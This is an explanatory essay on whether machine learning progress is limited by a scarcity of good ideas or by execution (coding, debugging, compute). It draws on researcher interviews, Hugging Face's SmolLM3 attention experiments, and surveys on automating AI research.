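# Are machine learning research ideas plentiful, and is execution what limits progress?

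## What the claim says and how a bottleneck is recognised

Machine learning researchers look for changes to models, training data and training methods that make AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. Much of the field now works on language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Many researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable of these models, say that ideas for improving them are plentiful and that progress is limited by coding, debugging and the number of experiments a team can run. Others reply that good ideas are scarce, or that the judgement to pick the right one is. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, discussed the Silicon Valley saying "ideas are cheap, execution is everything" with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He quoted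 a retort he had read online, "If ideas are so cheap, how come no one's having any ideas?", and said he saw truth in both.

The answer matters in practice because AI systems can now do much of the coding. If the bottleneck is coding and running experiments, these systems should speed up progress a lot. The gain will be smaller if the bottleneck is ideas or judgement, until AI systems can supply those too.

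### One project, step by step

*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes AI research as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides this loop into smaller steps: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) illustrates these steps with a real project. It is an unusually frank account of how Hugging Face, a company that publishes open AI models and tools, built SmolLM3, a small language model, and it includes an experiment on attention.

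Attention is the part of a language model that draws on earlier words to interpret the current one. Each token (a word or a piece of one) gets three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and passes on mostly the values of those that match best. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. While writing a reply, the model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, and this store grows with the length of the text. For the version of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), Hugging Face puts the store at 20 gigabytes for a text of 8,192 tokens, if every head keeps its own keys and values. Shrinking the store without making the model worse is therefore a problem worth choosing.

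Here, a candidate idea is a proposed change to a model, dataset or training method that the team has not yet tested, and *ideation* is producing such proposals. Candidate ideas come quickly. For example, all the attention heads could share one set of keys and values, small groups of heads could share a set, or the model could store a compressed version of them and unpack it when needed, as models from the Chinese company DeepSeek do.

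The next step is *selection*, which means deciding which candidates to test and which to drop. Researchers often call skill at it "research taste". Chan and colleagues' first stage covers both ideation and selection, but the two can be separated. A forecasting researcher who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also treats choosing experiments as a separate skill from implementing them. Hugging Face tested the sharing schemes but left out DeepSeek's compression scheme because its training software did not support compression at the time. The engineering work required therefore determined which idea was tested.

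*Execution* is everything between choosing an idea and having a trustworthy result. In this case it seems to need little coding, since the number of key-value sets is one line in a configuration file, but it also includes making the comparison fair. Giving all 32 heads their own keys and values adds more than 100 million parameters to a model of about 1.2 billion, and a model might do better just because it is larger. The team therefore removed two of the sixteen layers from that version.

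Debugging is worse, because the hardest bugs produce no error message. Hugging Face mentions a subtle bug in how its software split the model across chips, which damaged training without stopping it, and warns that a seemingly harmless library update can lead to days of searching for the cause of a drop in performance. Code can also run perfectly and still not test the intended idea. *AIM* (2026), a paper on automated research systems, treats this mismatch as a separate problem from managing and selecting ideas.

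Each variant required training the 1.2-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. The team then compared the training loss, which tracks how badly the model predicts text, and scores on standard question sets, though a couple of these were too noisy to help. The model did clearly worse than with full attention when sixteen or all 32 heads shared a set, and about as well when two, four or eight did. The team chose groups of four for SmolLM3.

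A change that works goes into the baseline, and the next candidate has to beat the new baseline. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model can be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps a small model needs longer trials before it should be trusted. The company ran over 100 such tests for SmolLM3. The tests and debugging used 161,280 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

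Three more terms describe how such a loop performs. *Experiment throughput* is the number of informative experiments a team completes in a given time. *Experiment compute* is the computing power a team uses to try things out, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. The *hit rate* is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be real improvements. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI agent working for the researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments on a small language model in two days and found 20 improvements. Its throughput was 350 experiments a day, and its hit rate was about 3%, counting each experiment as one idea.

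### Three claims inside one slogan

People who say that ideas are easy to come by may mean any of three things. They may mean that candidate ideas are plentiful, so that a team never runs out of things to try. They may mean that good ideas are plentiful, so that many of the candidates would turn out to be improvements if someone tested them properly. Or they may mean that execution limits progress, in which case more coding or computing would help more than better ideas or better choices among them.

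It is easy to believe that candidate ideas are plentiful once one has seen how they arise. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to attention. A gate is a small learned filter that lets part of a signal through and damps the rest. It can go in at least five places, so this one idea yields at least five candidates. For each position, the team trained a 15-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error where lower is better.

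| Position of the gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| After the attention step | 5.761 |
| On the values | 5.820 |
| On the queries | 5.981 |
| On the keys | 6.016 |
| After the final output layer | 6.017 |

Two positions helped clearly. The gates on the keys and after the output layer did almost nothing. The gate on the queries looks like a modest success until one compares it with a duller use of the same resources: it added 201 million parameters, and when Qiu and colleagues spent 201 million parameters on extra query heads with no gate at all, perplexity fell further, to 5.953. Writing down the five candidates takes a minute. Finding out which of them were good took five large training runs and several carefully matched baselines. (Two out of five should not be taken for a typical hit rate, since this is a paper about an idea that worked.)

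A plausible idea can still fail when it is tried. Hugging Face notes that training on scientific papers often doesn't help and can make small models worse, even though papers seem like ideal text for a model that should know some science.

A team can have more candidate ideas than it can test and still be limited by a shortage of good ideas rather than by execution. For example, a team might have 40 candidates and the capacity to test 10 a quarter. Only two of the 40 would work, but the lead researcher judges ideas well enough that both are always among the first ten tested. Doubling the team's computers and programmers would let it test ten more candidates that quarter, but all ten would fail because the team has no third good idea.

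The most common form of the claim is probably "we have more ideas than we can try". This case shows that having more ideas than it can try does not by itself establish that execution is what holds a team back, though the case is extreme, since no real researcher judges that well.

### Why the slowest step need not be the bottleneck

A *bottleneck* here means the input that would raise progress most if there were a little more of it. This isn't necessarily the input that takes the most time. Researchers might spend an afternoon choosing an idea and six weeks coding and debugging it, but that alone doesn't make coding the bottleneck.

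Coding may be the bottleneck, but we can't tell from how much of the researchers' time it takes. Suppose a team has a single machine of the kind Hugging Face used, and each run takes a day and a half. The team can finish at most about twenty runs a month, however fast it codes. If coding fills most of the researchers' day but they already keep the machine busy, halving the coding time only lengthens the queue of experiments. Experiment compute is then the bottleneck, although it takes hardly any human time. But if the machine is idle half the month because the code isn't ready, halving the coding time lets the team run many more experiments.

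The claim that execution limits progress can refer to a shortage of skilled labour or of computing power. Better coding tools could relieve the shortage of labour, but they could relieve the shortage of computing power only indirectly, for instance by making each run more efficient. Two researchers who both make the claim may therefore disagree about what would help.

Selection can be a bottleneck even though it takes little time, because a poor choice wastes all the time that follows. If a researcher spends an afternoon picking the wrong project, the six weeks spent on it are wasted too. A second afternoon of thought might have been the quickest improvement available.

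Suppose a team has 40 candidate ideas and can test 10 of them a quarter. It picks no better than chance, and 1 in 20 of the ideas it tests works. As long as it has more candidates than tests, its expected number of successes is the number of tests multiplied by the hit rate, which is 10 × 1/20, or 0.5 a quarter.

| Change | Candidates | Tests a quarter | Hit rate | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
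| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Twice the candidates, same quality | 80 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 0.5 |
| Twice the tests | 40 | 20 | 1 in 20 | 1.0 |
| Better selection | 40 | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |

Doubling either the number of tests or the hit rate doubles the expected number of successes. Doubling the number of candidates doesn't change it, because the team already had more than it could test.

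Good ideas are as scarce here as they were for the team with the brilliant lead researcher, two in 40, but here more execution helps. Without a good judge, the only way to find the rare idea that works is to test more of them, so rarity makes execution more valuable. It makes execution less valuable when somebody can pick out the good ideas. The rarity of good ideas therefore doesn't really answer the claim that execution limits progress. The value of extra candidates also depends on whether the team has a good judge. A second list of 40 would bring two more successes for the team with the perfect judge, but none for this team.

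The table also shows the same gain from doubling the number of tests as from doubling the hit rate, so the choice between them depends on cost. Doubling the tests might mean doubling the computing budget. Doubling the hit rate might mean hiring one person who is unusually good at choosing ideas, or it might be impossible. Real returns are also less regular than the table suggests. A team that already tests its most promising ideas first will spend its extra ten tests on weaker ones and gain less than another half a success. A team that runs more tests may also learn from them and choose better next time, so that more testing raises the hit rate.

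The team would also find it hard to discover any of this from its own results. With ten tests a quarter and a hit rate of 1 in 20, about 60% of quarters would produce no successes, assuming the tests are independent. Doubling the number of tests cuts that to about 36%. The team would need several years of results to be confident that anything had changed. This is one reason experienced researchers can disagree in good faith about what limits them.

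Answering the question requires some outside evidence, and each kind addresses a different part of it. Public testimony and interviews can show what researchers feel they lack and how they spend their hours, but not what a little more of each input would do. Spending records show what laboratories choose to buy, and researchers use production estimates to try to measure how far more researchers could make up for less compute. The later fate of published methods gives some indication of how often ideas succeed. Experiments that keep the execution the same and vary the source of the ideas come closest to a direct test, though usually on small problems. If labour for coding and debugging is the bottleneck, improvements should arrive noticeably faster once AI systems do that labour cheaply.

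## What frontier laboratory researchers say in public

On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asks researchers what they do all day and presses them on their answers. In the March 2024 episode *How LLMs actually think*, he interviewed Sholto Douglas, who was working on Google's Gemini language models, and Trenton Bricken, who was at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Compute, taste or engineers

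Douglas described his work as a cycle of thinking of an idea, testing it at several model sizes, and working out what went wrong. He thought most people would be surprised by how much effort the last step takes. In his view, many researchers keep long lists of ideas they want to try, and the hard part is deciding which to pursue when they have poor information.

Researchers have poor information about which ideas work because nobody can afford to test every idea on a full-sized model. Instead, teams train a series of smaller models and extrapolate from the results. Some changes keep helping as predicted when the models grow, while others fall short of the prediction or even make a large model worse, so researchers have to guess which early gains will hold at larger sizes.

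Douglas therefore makes the first of the three claims, that candidate ideas are plentiful. He doesn't make the second, because he says many ideas that ought to work don't. He accepts part of the third, that execution limits progress, but he thinks the limit is mainly compute rather than engineering labour. Patel asked whether a top researcher with enough coding assistants would simply become much faster. Douglas replied that Google employs something like 180,000 people, and asked why it couldn't put thousands more of them on Gemini if engineering labour were the limit. He thought the Gemini team lacked compute and taste more than engineering.

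The puzzle doesn't quite prove his point, because a team can be short of engineering labour and still be unable to absorb more engineers. New people need time to learn a large shared codebase, and Douglas called the growth of a research team "a very complex organizational problem". An AI system that reads the whole codebase at once might not have that trouble, as Douglas noted later in the same conversation, so his argument is better evidence that hiring wouldn't help than that faster coding wouldn't.

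He also guessed that with ten times as much compute, the Gemini programme might move five times faster. Patel called this an elasticity of 0.5, meaning that 1% more compute would bring 0.5% more progress. If the elasticity is constant, the guess implies about 0.7, and doubling the compute would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Both figures are weak evidence, because Douglas was improvising and had said earlier that he worked mainly on inference (running finished models) and only partly on training new ones.

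Asked why laboratories short of compute for experiments don't take some from their final training runs, Douglas replied that the big runs are informative too, because some behaviour appears only at scale. A laboratory that ran only small experiments might find many improvements that disappear in the large model.

Bricken works on interpretability, the attempt to find out what happens inside a trained model. His team also had more ideas than it could test, but when Douglas named compute and taste as the limits, Bricken objected that this was true "for the Gemini team". His own team badly wanted more good engineers. The two accounts are compatible, since a group that studies existing models may well need people more than chips. Bricken thus makes the labour version of the third claim, while Douglas makes the compute version and adds taste.

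By May 2025 both men were at Anthropic, and Bricken was making a stronger claim. He told Patel, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, that there was "so much low-hanging fruit" and too few people to work on it. He had wanted people to work on five projects in a fellowship programme but was mentoring only one. His team was six times as large as when he joined, but it still lacked the capacity to explore everything that looked obvious.

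This comes close to the second claim, that good ideas are plentiful, because "low-hanging fruit" means work that is worth doing. But Bricken could hardly know how many of his other four projects would have worked.

### Screening ideas at small scale

In the 2025 conversation, Douglas said that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), estimates that 5% of his ideas work. Shazeer himself gave a lower figure in *25 years at Google*, Patel's interview with him and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. He said that even for a brilliant researcher, a brilliant idea that seems "just certain to work" has a 2% chance of working.

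Neither number comes from a count, and the 2% came up in a discussion of breakthroughs, so modest improvements may be more common. The gap still matters to whoever pays for the experiments, because a researcher needs 45 independent tests for a 90% chance of at least one success at a 5% success rate, and 114 at 2%.

Shazeer thinks few candidate ideas are good, and he treats their rarity as a reason to emphasise execution. Since most attempts fail, he argues for making a hundred of them, or a million. Like the imaginary team without a good judge, he can't reliably tell beforehand which of his own ideas will work, even though other researchers admire his judgement.

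Dean said the team sets up a problem at a thousandth of full scale, tries 100,000 ideas on it and scales up only the promising ones. If each small test uses a thousandth of the compute of a full-sized experiment, all 100,000 tests together use as much as 100 full-sized experiments. Those promising ideas then have to work at medium and larger scales before they enter the recipe for the next model. Shazeer complained that researchers all want to run their experiments at maximum scale instead, which he called "a human problem".

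Even after passing the screen, improvements that work separately may not work together. When Patel asked how often they don't, Shazeer said half the time. Dean gave the example of a new way of handling video that interferes with a new way of updating the model's parameters. Bugs complicate matters further, because neural networks tolerate errors so well that a mistake in the code may make the model only slightly worse. Occasionally a team discovers an improvement by accident because a bug makes the model better.

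Shazeer also said that experiments at the largest scale don't speed up, because only one runs at a time and the team has to study it to work out why it is or isn't succeeding. Dean suggested adding more hardware to address this.

In the same conversation, Shazeer said that laboratories have "plenty of compute", roughly a million times what it took to train the original transformer. He and Douglas seem to disagree, probably because they were thinking of different experiments. A laboratory can have ample compute to test ideas at a tiny scale but too little to check which of the promising ones hold up in a large model. Cheap, fast coding would then help most with the small tests and least with the large ones. Dean hoped that researchers could explore ideas 100 times faster by steering an automated search instead of managing each experiment by hand. Even then, the final checks in large models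 would take as long as they do now.

Douglas was optimistic in 2025 even about AI systems with no special talent for ideas. He said that if they could implement whatever Shazeer thought of, so that Shazeer worked 100 times as fast, the result would still be "kind of wild". Patel pointed out that Shazeer probably already lacks the compute to try all his ideas.

Patel also asked how many improvements come from deep understanding and how many from trial and error. He thought that DeepSeek's compressed store of keys and values had required insight. Douglas guessed that DeepSeek had found its method for spreading work evenly across the parts of its models by trying many options. Bricken described a combination of the two, in which a researcher has a hunch about a core problem, thinks of ten ways to solve it and tries them all. On this account, the ten solutions are easy to come up with, but the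 hunch may be harder. People may therefore disagree about whether ideas are scarce because some are counting hunches and others are counting solutions.

### Whether Sutskever changed his mind

Ilya Sutskever told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the world now has more companies than ideas. He meant that the companies were all pursuing the same approach, not that researchers had run out of settings to adjust. From about 2020 to 2025, by his dating, companies could reliably improve their models by training larger ones on more data. They all did this because it was a safer investment than telling researchers to go away and come up with something.

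Sutskever says research has two bottlenecks, ideas and the ability to bring them to life, which includes both compute and engineering. Which one limits progress depends on the period. In the 1990s, by his account, compute was the bottleneck, because researchers had some pretty good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Compute has since grown so much that a laboratory can test a new idea without having the most compute in the world. He acknowledges that compute still gives some competitors an advantage when they all build the same kind of system.

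In a 2023 interview, when Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist, Patel asked him how he divided his time between setting up training runs and coming up with whole new ideas. Sutskever called new ideas "a modest part of the work", but added that he also spent a lot of time on them. He said the main activity was understanding why a network behaved as it did, what might have gone wrong and which experiment to run next. He described his early work on ImageNet, a large image-recognition dataset, as a new understanding of very old things. The interview has a chapter titled "New ideas are overrated", which makes his later remarks sound like a reversal, but he doesn't use that phrase in the conversation.

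That answer described how he spent his time, which doesn't identify the bottleneck. He also used "understanding" to cover both analyzing results, which belongs to execution, and choosing the next experiment, which is selection. So he was not saying that coding and computing held research back. Elsewhere in the 2023 interview, he said that hardware did not stop him from trying the ideas he wanted to try. On how AI might help with AI research, he said that "the bottleneck there is good ideas, good insights".

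On this evidence, he changed his mind about the prospects of the existing approach, but not about what research needs. In 2023 he expected it to go "really, really far", though probably not all the way. By 2025 he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, which makes a new approach more valuable. By then he was also running a start-up whose case depends entirely on having different ideas.

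Patel pointed out that the transformer didn't become famous at once, and that people were convinced as they tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how Sutskever's company, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which was brittle without the compute that its rivals have.

Sutskever replied that the gap between his company and its larger rivals is smaller than it looks. His company had raised $3 billion, he said, and the rivals spend much of their money on sales staff, product features and serving customers. Patel countered that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said that OpenAI has to divide its compute among many more projects, and that nobody needs the largest possible scale to prove that something really different works.

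Patel had asked how the company would tell good ideas from bad ones, but most of this reply is about how much compute it has. At Shazeer's 2% success rate, a list of 50 ideas would contain one success on average and would have a 36% chance of containing none. Small tests would not settle which ideas are good if Douglas is right that early successes can vanish at scale.

Sutskever came closer to an answer at the end of the interview, when Patel asked him about research taste. He looks for ideas that are simple, beautiful and inspired by the brain in the right way. When an idea has all these qualities, he trusts it even if an experiment contradicts it, because an undiscovered bug can make a good idea fail. Researchers do need some way of deciding whether to keep debugging or give up. But the same confidence would keep a researcher working on a bad idea, and only the eventual result would show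 whether the idea was good. The best argument for trusting Sutskever's taste is his record, which very few people can match.

### Anthropic's case for perspiration

*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published through the Anthropic Institute in June 2026, makes the most developed argument that execution is what counts. Favaro and Clark concede that a few ideas have changed the field, such as the transformer and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token. But they say such ideas arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Favaro and Clark think AI systems are now very good at this work. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and add that machines are taking over the perspiration. In their view, large-scale progress depends mostly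 on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how fast.

They raise the main objection, which is that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and people still do that. They say it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce the necessary judgement. They reply that even if Claude never acquires it, people who hand over everything else can each direct far more research than before. They also say this judgement may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a while and then learn, relying on Anthropic's internal comparisons of Claude's judgement with that of its researchers.

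The weak point is the step from "most of the work" to "most of what matters". Suppose that choosing directions takes 5% of researchers' working time and AI systems do the other 95% instantly. Research would then go at most 20 times faster, however good the systems became, because choosing directions would still take as long as before. Favaro and Clark accept this logic, known in computing as Amdahl's law, and report that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A twentyfold speed-up would still be extraordinary, but it assumes that experiments run instantly, which they don't, and that people would choose directions just as well when choosing 20 times as many.

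Big ideas could also contribute a lot despite being rare. If the transformer made possible the many small improvements that followed it, counting improvements would greatly understate its importance. Anthropic describes a scenario in which progress depends on a big idea in a similar way, stalling until someone finds a replacement for the transformer, though Favaro and Clark think a stall is unlikely.

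They also report that staff who work with Claude now produce far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. This repeats the claim that ideas are plentiful, and AI systems have apparently made them more so. The surplus also makes it harder to choose which ideas to pursue.

### Which way the testimony leans

Most of these people work at the laboratories with the most compute, so compute should seem less scarce to them than it does to most researchers. They should also run out of ideas sooner, because more compute lets a laboratory try its ideas faster. Douglas and Bricken still have long lists of ideas to try, which makes it more plausible that candidate ideas are plentiful.

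A different bias makes good ideas look more common than they are. Laboratories hire people who have good ideas, and podcasters invite the most successful of them. Someone who has never been short of ideas may not notice that other people are. These researchers have probably also thrown out their worst ideas before counting, so their hit rates partly reflect their good judgement. An ordinary researcher, or an AI system, might have a lower hit rate than Shazeer's 2%.

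Secrecy can make it hard for outsiders to judge how plentiful ideas are. Sutskever told Patel that he had many opinions about why people learn so much more reliably than AI systems, but that circumstances prevented him from discussing them. If companies keep their best ideas private, outsiders will think ideas are scarcer than they are, which may partly explain the retort "how come no one's having any ideas?" But secrecy also lets anyone claim to have many good ideas without others being able to check.

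The speakers also have commercial interests in what they say. A company that needs billions for data centres benefits if investors believe, as Douglas said in 2024, that more compute "would just directly convert into progress". Anthropic sells the AI systems that would carry out the research ideas. Sutskever has less compute than his rivals and needs his backers to believe that ideas can make up for it. Bricken's remark about a shortage of engineers was partly meant to recruit them. Remarks that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight, such as Shazeer's admission that nearly all brilliant ideas fail and Anthropic's that choosing problems may matter most.

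These sources are not very independent. Apart from Anthropic's essay, all of the statements come from conversations with one host, who calls two of his guests good friends, and the 5% figure is one guest's memory of what another says. Their disagreements roughly follow their jobs. Bricken, who studies trained models, wants engineers. Douglas wanted compute when he was helping to train very large models, and Sutskever, who is pursuing a new approach, thinks the world is short of ideas. The bottleneck may differ between kinds of research, or each researcher may have noticed the shortage closest to him.

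## What interview studies of AI researchers found

Researchers who go on podcasts are unusually successful, and they know that employers and competitors may be listening. Interview studies avoid the second problem by letting people speak anonymously. Three such studies bear on whether ideas or execution limits AI research, though none of the interviewers asked that question directly.

### Where a researcher's time goes

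Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reported on one-hour interviews with eight researchers and engineers. He recruited them through their publications, his professional contacts and referrals. He did the work at Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. Four interviewees had experience developing large language models, at frontier laboratories or on leading open-source projects. Two were graduate students, and two spent more time managing than doing research.

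Owen asked AI researchers to describe a typical day and sorted their answers into tasks. He also recorded which tasks they thought AI could take over most easily.

| Stage | Task | Example | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating hypotheses | High-level planning | Choosing a research direction | Harder |
| Creating hypotheses | Detailed planning | Turning an idea into an experiment plan | Unclear |
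| Designing experiments | Prototype engineering | Writing code to try a new model design | Easier |
| Designing experiments | Performance engineering | Making the code use less memory | Unclear |
| Designing experiments | Debugging | Reproducing an error and finding its cause | Easier |
| Running experiments | Organising distributed training | Dividing up the available chips | Unclear |
| Running experiments | Monitoring training runs | Checking logs for failures | Easier |
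| Analysing results | Analysing results | Working out why a model behaved as it did | Harder |

Ideation and selection both belong to the first stage, and the other three stages are execution. The interviewees thought analysing results would be about as hard to automate as planning, so an AI system that coded perfectly would still leave part of execution to people.

Six of the eight researchers interviewed stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their accounts suggest that these take little time. All eight said engineering and debugging were important and slow. One called the choice of topic "high leverage", because a project on an unimportant topic stays unimportant. The same researcher expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method.

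Owen then described two engineering tests for AI agents and asked what it would mean if an agent could pass them. In the first, the agent must replace a working model's attention with a sparse version, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones, and then train and evaluate the result. In the second, it must fix a bug caused by operations overlapping incorrectly on a graphics chip. Six of the eight researchers said that an agent that could do this would take over work that fills a substantial share of their hours, in some cases half or more.

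Individual estimates varied widely. One person thought an agent that could run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, while another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Part of the difference is luck, because the first person had recently spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, which is almost exactly what the test involves.

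The sceptic also gave a reason that would still apply if agents were much better. This person said that when nobody has done something before, writing the code yourself is part of the research, because you notice each decision and can return to it when something goes wrong. Another interviewee worried that when an agent reports that a method didn't work, the researcher has to decide whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake. A laboratory that used agents to screen thousands of ideas would face this problem constantly, because a badly run test can make a good idea look like a bad one.

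### What the hours leave out

The researchers Owen interviewed reported spending most of their time on engineering. Reported hours are poor evidence of what limits progress, partly because the step that takes the most time isn't necessarily the bottleneck.

Owen says it is unclear how to measure the time researchers spend on hypotheses, because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. Researchers can also go back from coding to forming new hypotheses when they find a bug or an odd result. Someone who has a good idea in the fourth hour of debugging will probably report four hours of debugging, so ideas may seem quick partly because the slow work that produces them is counted as something else.

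Counting hours also leaves out what people would do with the time they saved. An agent that instantly did 60% of someone's work would let them produce 2.5 times as much, but only if they could fill the freed time with more of the same mix of work. A shortage of chips or good ideas could prevent that. One of Owen's interviewees similarly said that the effect on progress might be much greater or smaller than an estimate based on hours.

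Researchers have some choice over how they spend their time, so someone who thought another hour of planning would be worth more than another hour of debugging would presumably plan for longer. How they divide their hours is therefore evidence only of what they expect to gain from their own next hour. A colleague with better judgement might choose a better project in the same amount of time, and a record of hours would not show the difference.

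The interviewees' accounts of how they spend their time may not be accurate either. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Experienced software developers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had saved them time. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time coding and searching for information, and more time writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and sitting idle. Owen recommends similar recordings for AI researchers. His interviewees described their working days in 2024, so a new study would probably find that researchers now divide their time differently.

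In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had reduced the time they spent coding, but logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed rose each month. Both could be true if they were writing faster, so time spent coding may be a poor measure of how much code gets written.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked them separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected a gap because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

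If that explanation is right, the gap suggests what happens when execution becomes easier. People carry out more of their ideas, but the additional ones are worth less, presumably because people were already pursuing the most valuable ones. A threefold increase in speed then produces much less than a threefold increase in progress.

These numbers are not very reliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. It could see the resulting public work for two of them, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

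### If labour were nearly unlimited

Forethought, a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI, published *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* in March 2025. The study relies on a thought experiment instead of hours. Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson conducted the interviews a year before publication, with five current or former employees of leading AI companies whom they knew through their professional networks.

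Each interviewee was asked to imagine that the company replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the original but thinking 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. The compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

The interviewers asked how much faster a past project would have gone and what would have stopped it from going even faster. Then they asked about the overall pace of AI progress. They also read out possible ways to get more from the available compute, such as avoiding bugs or running smaller experiments, and asked how much each would help.

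Most of the researchers said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said experiments already had to wait for compute. The researchers' guesses for the overall speed-up mostly fell between 2 and 20 times, far below 900.

If progress grows as labour raised to some power *a* while compute follows its usual path, the low guess requires 900^*a* = 2, so *a* = ln 2 / ln 900, or about 0.10. The high guess requires 900^*a* = 20, so *a* is about 0.44. Doubling the labour would then speed up progress by about 7% on the low guess and 36% on the high one.

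The low guess doesn't show that doubling labour would speed up research by only 7% today, because the power relating labour to speed may not be constant. Suppose half of a project's time goes on work that more people could do faster, and half on experiments that extra labour wouldn't speed up. With 900 times the labour, the project would go almost twice as fast, as in the low guess, but doubling the labour would already make it a third faster. A researcher could therefore give the lowest guess and still think that labour is a serious limit now. Statistical work doesn't settle the matter. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite answers from two models of how labour and compute combine.

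The scenario also makes people more likely to name compute as the bottleneck. If labour becomes 900 times as plentiful and compute doesn't, compute will look scarce, whatever was scarce before. The researcher who said experiments were already waiting for compute gives better evidence about the present than the four who discussed only the imaginary company.

As with Google's small-scale screening, faster coding would help small experiments more than large ones. Large experiments have fewer bugs to remove because teams have usually tried them at a smaller scale first. But small experiments can miss good ideas that work only on larger models. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, OpenAI's early language models, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4.

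### How much better choices would add

The five researchers disagreed widely about how much it would help to choose and design experiments better, as their individual estimates in the table show. The overall figures cover all the periods that each person considered, and the other columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
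|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times as fast | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

Researcher 1's guess of 1.5 times, for progress that would normally take three years, implies a power of only 0.06. Researcher 5's answers are harder to interpret, because multiplying all of the estimated savings together, including 5% for dividing resources better, gives about 1.5 times at most, yet the overall guess is at least 3 times. Other gains, such as faster coding, may account for the difference, or the numbers may be inconsistent, since they were improvised answers to a very strange question.

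Interviewees argued that choosing experiments better might bring only small gains because many people already choose well, noisy results limit how well anyone can choose, and past experiments give little guidance about new directions. Interviewees also suggested reasons to expect larger gains. AI systems could read the entire research literature and share ideas across the whole field. The value of experiments might also follow a power law, with a few worth far more than all the others, so a company that ran more of those few would gain a great deal.

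Forethought's scenario can't settle this disagreement, because the copies have more time to think about which experiment to run but the same skills and taste as the people they replace. The interviewees were therefore guessing how much the extra time would help. A system with much better judgement than today's best researchers might help more.

Selection and execution are also hard to separate in these estimates. One interviewee pointed out that a "bug" could include running an experiment and realising afterwards that the question was misguided. Part of the gain from having no bugs would then come from choosing better questions.

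Selection came up again in a larger interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field and colleagues found ten of the 25 through contacts and recommendations, eight through conference workshops, and seven by searching for papers on subjects such as self-improving AI. They asked how AI might automate AI research, what risks this would bring and what governments should do.

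Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished ideation from execution, and they often expected ideation to be harder to automate. Some called it creativity and others research taste, so "ideation" here includes choosing among ideas as well as generating them. Two interviewees separated these. They thought that AI systems could easily produce large numbers of ideas and that the difficulty was validation, telling the good ones from the bad.

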